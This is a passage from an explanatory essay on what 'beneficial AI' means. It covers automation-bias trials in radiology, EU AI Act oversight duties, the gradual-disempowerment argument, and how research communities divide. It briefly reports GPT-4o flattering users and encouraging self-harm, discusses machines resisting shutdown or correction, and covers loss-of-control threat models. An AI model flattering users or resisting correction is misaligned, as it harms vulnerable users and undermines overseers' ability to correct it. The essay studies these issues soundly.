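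HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 cancers between screenings per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 without it, so screening with AI met the trial's test for being no worse than screening without it. Radiologists also had 44% less reading, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. A person still looked at every image, so the trial supports sharing the work but did not test a machine working alone.

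### Overseers who defer too readily

Although the kidney doctors often rejected good advice, other doctors accept bad advice, a tendency researchers call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

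These radiologists had full authority to disagree, but most failed to use it when it was needed. The product was imaginary and made many mistakes, so the figures do not apply directly to hospitals. Explanations may not solve the problem. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, biased answers from a model greatly reduced the benefit doctors got from it, and showing them the model's reasoning did not restore that benefit.

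There is some evidence, though, that doctors do not simply copy a chatbot's suggestions. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell them apart. This is weaker evidence that the doctors judged each suggestion well, since they might have ignored useful ones too.

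### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
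- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely, with a "stop" button or something similar.

The measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

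None of this applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law regulates, such as medical devices.

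Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly treats human control as a means, because the stated purpose of oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not specify what to do when a supervisor increases those risks. Its proportionality rule might justify lighter supervision of a very accurate system, but it does not obviously permit removing supervision altogether.

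The Act's duty concerning automation bias is also modest. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that providers must enable people to be aware of the bias, and that responsibility for reducing it is divided unevenly between providers and the organisations that use the systems. Awareness does not guarantee better judgement. A warning about trusting machines too much could even worsen the decisions of doctors like those in the kidney trial, who already rejected about half of the suggestions that would have corrected them. A regulator could learn more by inserting known errors into a supervisor's work and counting how many she catches and how many right answers she changes.

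### Many welcome delegations

Handing thousands of tasks to AI might not improve the results, even if handing over each one does. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose influence over society without any AI system seizing power. Ammann, a co-author, now directs the Safeguarded AI programme.

The argument starts from the claim that economies, governments and cultures now serve people fairly well. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and boycotts, but these systems also depend on human work. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it cannot neglect all of them, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on things they want.

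AI that does this work better or more cheaply would remove the dependence. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and so have less need to answer to their citizens. Competition would make the change hard to resist, because a company that insisted on human approval for every decision could lose to one that did not, and countries would face similar pressure from rivals.

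The people affected might welcome each step. Ana's hospital gets better diagnoses, her tax office replies within minutes, and her shopping costs less. The loss of influence does not require any machine to disobey anyone, so solving Russell's problem for each machine separately would not prevent it.

Protecting people in one area may weaken them in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. People can still buy what they need, but they now depend on the government for income, while it no longer depends on them for revenue.

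Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Anyone who judges control by its results would want to prevent that. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today but have less and less influence over the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards do not fall, which suggests that they value control for more than the comfort and safety it brings.

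*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios in which people gradually lose power assume that AI progress continues uninterrupted throughout. Building AI requires chips, electricity and stable trade. If AI eroded the institutions that supply these, progress might stall before people lost their influence permanently, though the collapse of those institutions would also be a cause for concern.

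The comparison with oil states is also open to doubt, because Norway became rich from oil and stayed a democracy. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still taxes its citizens heavily. Its example shows that strong institutions can survive such wealth, but not that they would survive the end of most paid work.

Kulveit and colleagues support their case with mechanisms and historical parallels, but no measurement yet shows that the whole process is under way. Still, their argument shows a weakness in judging control one task at a time. A hospital trial that compares the accuracy of two ways of diagnosing Ana cannot detect whether citizens are losing the power to change how hospitals work.

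### Evidence that would favour each view

A hospital could randomly assign patients to three arrangements. In the first, the machine's diagnosis is final. In the second, a doctor can overrule it at any time. In the third, a doctor reviews only the cases that the machine marks as uncertain. Researchers would track the patients' health and count rare, serious errors separately. If patients did best when the machine's diagnosis was final, the case for the doctor's veto as a means to good results would be much weaker.

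The hospital could test whether patients value control for itself by telling them how accurate each arrangement is and letting them choose. If many accepted a less accurate one to keep a say in the decision, and still endorsed that choice a year later, control would be part of what they want, and a machine that served their preferences would have to respect it. If nearly everyone gave up control and did not regret it, someone who thinks control is good in itself could still say that they had lost something. A trial cannot settle that claim, because it depends on whether anything can be good for people who do not care about it.

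Russell's approach would gain support if capable machines still accepted correction after researchers had given them a confident but false belief about what someone wanted. If the machines resisted, people would need control that did not depend on the machine's uncertainty. Records of how verified systems fail in use would help test the formal approach. If serious failures almost never came from situations outside the world model or from a badly chosen specification, proofs could safely replace more of the checking people do now.

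To track gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues propose measures such as AI's share of the economy and of major company decisions. Those figures would measure how much people had delegated, but not whether they could take it back. Researchers could also record how often voters, customers or staff try to return a task to people, and how often they succeed. If they still succeeded after years of heavy AI use, the critics would have the better case. If attempts kept failing even with majority support, each new delegation would need a stronger justification than better results on the task.

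## Does the chosen definition change the research?

Disputes about whether control is good in itself, or whether preferences measure a person's good, matter in practice only if they affect what researchers study or developers build. Groups that hold different definitions do produce different work, but it is harder to tell whether the definitions cause the difference.

### What each group produces

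The table describes typical work. Many projects belong in more than one column, and the last row gives examples only.

| | Human-centred | Welfare | Human-compatible | Provably beneficial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical question | Can people understand, use and overrule the system? | Are people's lives better some months later? | How can a machine serve preferences it has to learn? | Does the system stay within its specification? |
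| Usual method | Interviews, workshops and usability tests | Surveys, and trials that follow people over time | Game theory and simulation | Formal models and proofs |
| Measure of success | Tasks completed, errors, and control | Health, mood, relationships and skill | The reward that the person and the machine share | A valid proof or a limit on risk |
| Where it appears | Conferences on human-computer interaction | Journals, preprints and company reports | Machine-learning conferences and preprints | Preprints and programme reports |
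| Who pays | Universities and company laboratories | AI companies and universities | Open Philanthropy, through its grant to CHAI | The British government, through ARIA |

A usability test can take an afternoon, while a study of loneliness takes months. A doctoral student with three years of funding therefore has a reason to avoid welfare research, even if the student cares most about welfare.

### Topics on their lists

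Tahaei, Constantinides and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI*, searched the proceedings of four conferences for papers that used any of the three terms anywhere in the text. They removed papers that did not discuss these subjects and sorted the remaining 164 into six themes, placing some papers in more than one. Governance was the largest theme, with 94 papers, followed by fairness with 71 and explainability with 41. Only 23 papers dealt with human flourishing, on subjects ranging from children's use of robots to the low pay of people who label training data. Privacy had 19 papers and security had 10. Just over half of the 164 used qualitative methods such as interviews.

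None of the six themes covers machines that resist being switched off, or proofs about what an AI system will do. This is partly because of the search terms, which would have missed a paper on assistance games that used none of the three phrases. The search also dates from May 2023, before most of the research on how chatbots affect their users.

For safety research, the closest equivalent is the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities from an international meeting of academics, company staff and officials. Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues coordinated the first edition, *The Singapore Consensus* (2025). Casper and Mindermann were among the lead writers of the second, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July 2026.

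| Topic | The 164 papers | Singapore, 2025 | Singapore, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 71 papers | No section of its own | No section of its own |
| Flourishing | 23 papers | Mental health is one of many effects to study in field tests | Mental health is a priority area, with trials and work on flattery |
| Preferences that conflict or change | Not a theme | A separate entry | A brief mention among open problems |
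| Formal guarantees | Not a theme | A section on design and another on verification | A shorter section on verification |
| Loss of control | Not a theme | A section | A section |

Both editions cover only technical research, mainly on general-purpose AI, so they would leave out Shneiderman's pain pump and many of the governance papers no matter how their contributors defined benefit.

In the 2025 edition, a specification was supposed to capture "user or societal intent", which the 2026 edition changed to "user or societal benefit". This may be a change of wording rather than of definition, because in both editions checking a specification means making sure it meets the needs of the user, developer or society.

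The rest of the revision does not clearly follow from the new word either. The 2025 edition called for ways to help people examine and update their own preferences. The 2026 edition has only one sentence on the subject, about how to define a user's true goals when preferences are "malleable, constructed, or incomplete". The new attention to mental health fits the word "benefit", but Casper and Mindermann attribute it to events, including suicides in which language models had been involved. They also say quantitative verification is not yet practical for the most advanced systems.

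### Three medication assistants

To see what a definition can change, suppose three teams each design an assistant to remind Ana, the forgetful retired woman from the earlier examples, to take her tablets. All the figures are made up.

| Design | Missed doses a month | Ana's satisfaction, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A: stops reminding her when she tells it to | 6 | 9 |
| B: keeps insisting, and alerts her family | 1 | 5 |
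| C: follows a plan that she reviews every week | 3 | 8 |

A team that prioritises immediate preferences would choose A, and one that prioritises health would choose B. A human-centred team would probably choose C, because Ana sets the rules and gets help following them. The teams would also do different research. The first might work on the tone of the reminders and the second on a sensor in the pillbox, while the third would check whether Ana understands the plan and knows how to change it.

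However, the definitions conflict less than this suggests. Russell's machine would treat "stop reminding me" as evidence about what Ana wants. She might be busy watching a film, or the tablets might be making her sick. Depending on what it learned, the machine could behave like any of the three designs. Welfare also covers more than missed doses. If Ana falls out with her daughter over the alerts, a welfare researcher might also prefer C.

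One way to combine the two columns is to subtract a penalty $k$ from Ana's satisfaction for each missed dose:

$$A = 9 - 6k, \qquad B = 5 - k, \qquad C = 8 - 3k$$

C scores highest when $k$ is between 1/3 and 1.5, A when it is lower, and B when it is higher. For a vitamin tablet, $k$ might be close to zero, and for a drug that prevents strokes it might be well above 1.5. Two teams with different definitions could therefore agree about both. For medicines between these extremes, they would have to decide how much satisfaction a missed dose is worth, which depends partly on their view of what is good for Ana.

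Engineers could add a proved limit to all three designs, for example that the assistant never tells Ana to take a tablet within eight hours of the last one she recorded. This would protect her from some overdoses. It would not help in choosing between the designs, because all three would satisfy it and it does not address missed doses.

The hardest case is when Ana goes through the plan with her doctor, understands the risk and still wants the reminders to stop. The team behind C then has to decide whether to let her switch off the support. If they do, her missed doses could rise to six a month. Someone who measures health would call that a failure, but someone who follows considered preferences would not.

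### Rules that companies publish

Companies that train general-purpose assistants have to decide such cases for millions of people. Casper and Mindermann say an emerging best practice is for developers to publish a "specification" or "constitution" that sets out acceptable behaviour, and they cite OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. The boundary is hard to draw because the same laboratory protocol can be used for medicine or for a weapon, and because a user can split a harmful task into parts that each look innocent.

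A document of this kind has to combine what users ask for, their long-term well-being, their autonomy, and any limits that no user can remove. These limits override the other three by definition. If one limit is never to recommend a dangerous dose, Ana cannot change that by insisting.

Most requests are far from any fixed limit, so the document's ranking of the other criteria matters more often. When Ana asks for the reminders to stop, her request and her autonomy favour stopping, but her well-being may count against it. A rule that put well-being first would lead to something like B. A rule that put autonomy first might require the assistant to explain the risk once and then obey, which leads to A if Ana has made up her mind and to C if she would rather have a plan. A document that required the assistant to respect Ana and care about her, without guidance on conflicts, would leave the choice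 to the model and whoever rates its answers.

A researcher who wants to know which definition a company really uses would learn most from cases in which two criteria conflict. The researcher would also have to test the model, because a company may not know how its own product behaves. Casper and Mindermann report that in April 2025 OpenAI's evaluations failed to detect how excessively GPT-4o agreed with users, some of whom it encouraged in unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

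### How separate the researchers are

If the definitions divide researchers, people who hold different ones should rarely work together. The best evidence concerns a related division, between AI safety and AI ethics. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keyword lists and a language model, in that order, to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. Only 9.5% of these were mixed, meaning that they matched keywords from both lists. The rest matched only safety keywords or only ethics keywords, and were classed as pure safety or pure ethics.

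They then examined co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the set. They mainly found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers.

The overall figure is higher than both of the others because a collaboration between the fields counts against each field separately but only once in the total. For every 100 collaborations between two safety researchers, the percentages imply about 77 between two ethics researchers and 36 between a researcher from each field. The share within a field is then 177 out of 213, or 83.1%.

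This calculation has to exclude authors whose work mixes the two fields, who make up 51% of the 4,564, so the headline figure describes only the more specialised half of the researchers. The separation among those specialists is real, since only about half of their collaborations would stay within a field if they chose co-authors without regard to field. But describing the fields as two isolated communities leaves out most of the people who have worked in both.

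Roytburg and Miller also conclude that the links between the fields depend on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration would exist in the same network even if the fields were not divided. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each field are connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled.

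The study cannot show how separate the four definitions' supporters are. It treats Russell's approach and guaranteed safe AI as parts of the same field. Its twelve conferences do not include CHI or CSCW, which supplied 102 of the 164 papers in the review by Tahaei and colleagues, so it misses much human-centred research. It also counts only joint papers, although researchers can use each other's work without writing together.

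Roytburg and Miller describe two arguments that keep the fields apart. Some ethics researchers complain that work on unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent away from addressing harms that people already suffer, while some engineers object that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a model. The division therefore doesn't seem to be mainly about what "beneficial" means, since two people could agree completely about what makes a life go well and still disagree about both arguments.

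Some prominent researchers work across these definitions. Russell and Tan Zhi-Xuan both co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper, although Russell proposes that machines satisfy human preferences and Zhi-Xuan is the first author of the main critique of that view. Both also contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Russell as a member of its steering committee. Russell's work also extends into ethics. Roytburg and Miller consulted an article on regulation that he co-wrote, among other works, when they compiled their ethics keywords.

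Russell and Zhi-Xuan disagree deeply about the definition of beneficial AI, but they can work together on guaranteed safe AI because its framework lets people choose the specification. They need to agree that a guarantee would be valuable, and can decide later what it should guarantee. Their collaboration shows that such a disagreement need not prevent joint research, though one example doesn't show how common this is.

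### Other explanations for what researchers study

Funding, rather than the chosen definition, could explain differences in research. Tahaei and colleagues cite a study of 149 academics at four prestigious North American universities. About half of those whose funding was known had received money from large technology companies. This gives companies a way to influence research, but it doesn't show that they did so. Roytburg and Miller partly attribute the division between safety and ethics to separate funding streams, but they did not measure funding.

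ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is a clearer case of research changing for reasons other than the chosen definition, because it turned from physical systems to cybersecurity while keeping its commitment to mathematical guarantees.

Researchers also study what they have data on. Sharma and colleagues could study Claude's users at very large scale because the project had access to Anthropic's records. A university researcher with the same idea of benefit might have had to recruit a few hundred volunteers. Location matters too. Of the 164 papers that Tahaei and colleagues reviewed, 47 studied people in North America and three studied people in Africa, although the definition of human-centred AI gives no reason to favour North Americans.

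Training and professional habit seem to matter as well. The papers in that review all used one of three closely related labels, yet those at CHI and CSCW were mostly qualitative, while those at AIES and FAccT, two newer conferences on the ethics of AI, were more theoretical. Researchers trained to interview users tend to keep using that method, and they send their papers to conferences whose reviewers respect it. This evidence is not conclusive, because the review combined the three labels. If papers at CHI mostly used "human-centred" and papers at FAccT mostly used "responsible", the labels could still explain part of the difference.

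Tahaei and colleagues ran the same search on US patent applications to see what industry does under these labels, and found 28 relevant ones.

| Theme | Share of papers | Share of patents |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 57% | 21% |
| Fairness | 43% | 39% |
| Explainability | 25% | 46% |
| Human flourishing | 14% | 14% |

Commercial incentives could be why explainability is so much more prominent among the patents, since a company can sell a tool that explains a decision more easily than a proposal for regulating AI. But part of the gap exists because conferences publish essays and reviews, which nobody can patent. The 28 applications are also too few to say much about the smaller themes.

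Incentives also affect whether anybody uses the research. According to Casper and Mindermann, developers could have prevented many recent incidents with methods that already existed. A better definition of benefit would have made little difference in those cases unless it had also given companies a stronger reason to act.

The definition probably matters most in theoretical work. Researchers who defined benefit as the right to contest a decision would have had little reason to prove the off-switch theorem. Carroll and colleagues studied changing preferences because they wanted to know which ones a machine should satisfy. Someone who rejected the aim of satisfying preferences could still use the results, but would probably not have chosen that question.

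In applied work, teams with different definitions can often run the same study. A trial of the three medication assistants could record missed doses, satisfaction and Ana's understanding of the plan for little more than the cost of recording just one of these. The teams would then disagree about which assistant was best, but they would be using the same data.

### Isolating the effect of the definition

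An experiment could control for the other explanations. A funder could recruit 60 research teams with similar training to improve medication assistants, and give them all the same budget, data and language model. It would randomly assign each team one of three definitions of success: satisfying considered preferences, improving welfare, or strengthening people's control. Each team would then write a research plan.

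Reviewers would read only the experiments and measurements in each plan, with the definition and its vocabulary removed, and guess which definition the team had received. Random guessing would get about 20 out of 60 right. A score of 27 or more would happen by luck less than 5% of the time, so it would be good evidence that the definition had shaped the plans. A score near 20 would suggest that its effect was small or that the reviewers could not detect it.

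However, teams might not follow their plans, and might have written what they thought the funder wanted to read. The funder could pay for all 60 projects and check two years later whether the differences remained. If teams that began with different definitions ran much the same trials, the practical demands of the work would have mattered more than the definition.

A funder could also provide evidence by replacing "intent" with "benefit" in one call for proposals and leaving a similar call alone, so that researchers could compare how the applications to each changed. The two Singapore lists do not allow such a comparison, because the technology, the incidents and many of the contributors changed in the same year as the wording. A company could run a more controlled test by training two copies of a model on the same data, with rules that differed only in whether autonomy or well-being came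 first. If both copies gave Ana the same answer when she asked for the reminders to stop, the order would have made no difference in her case.
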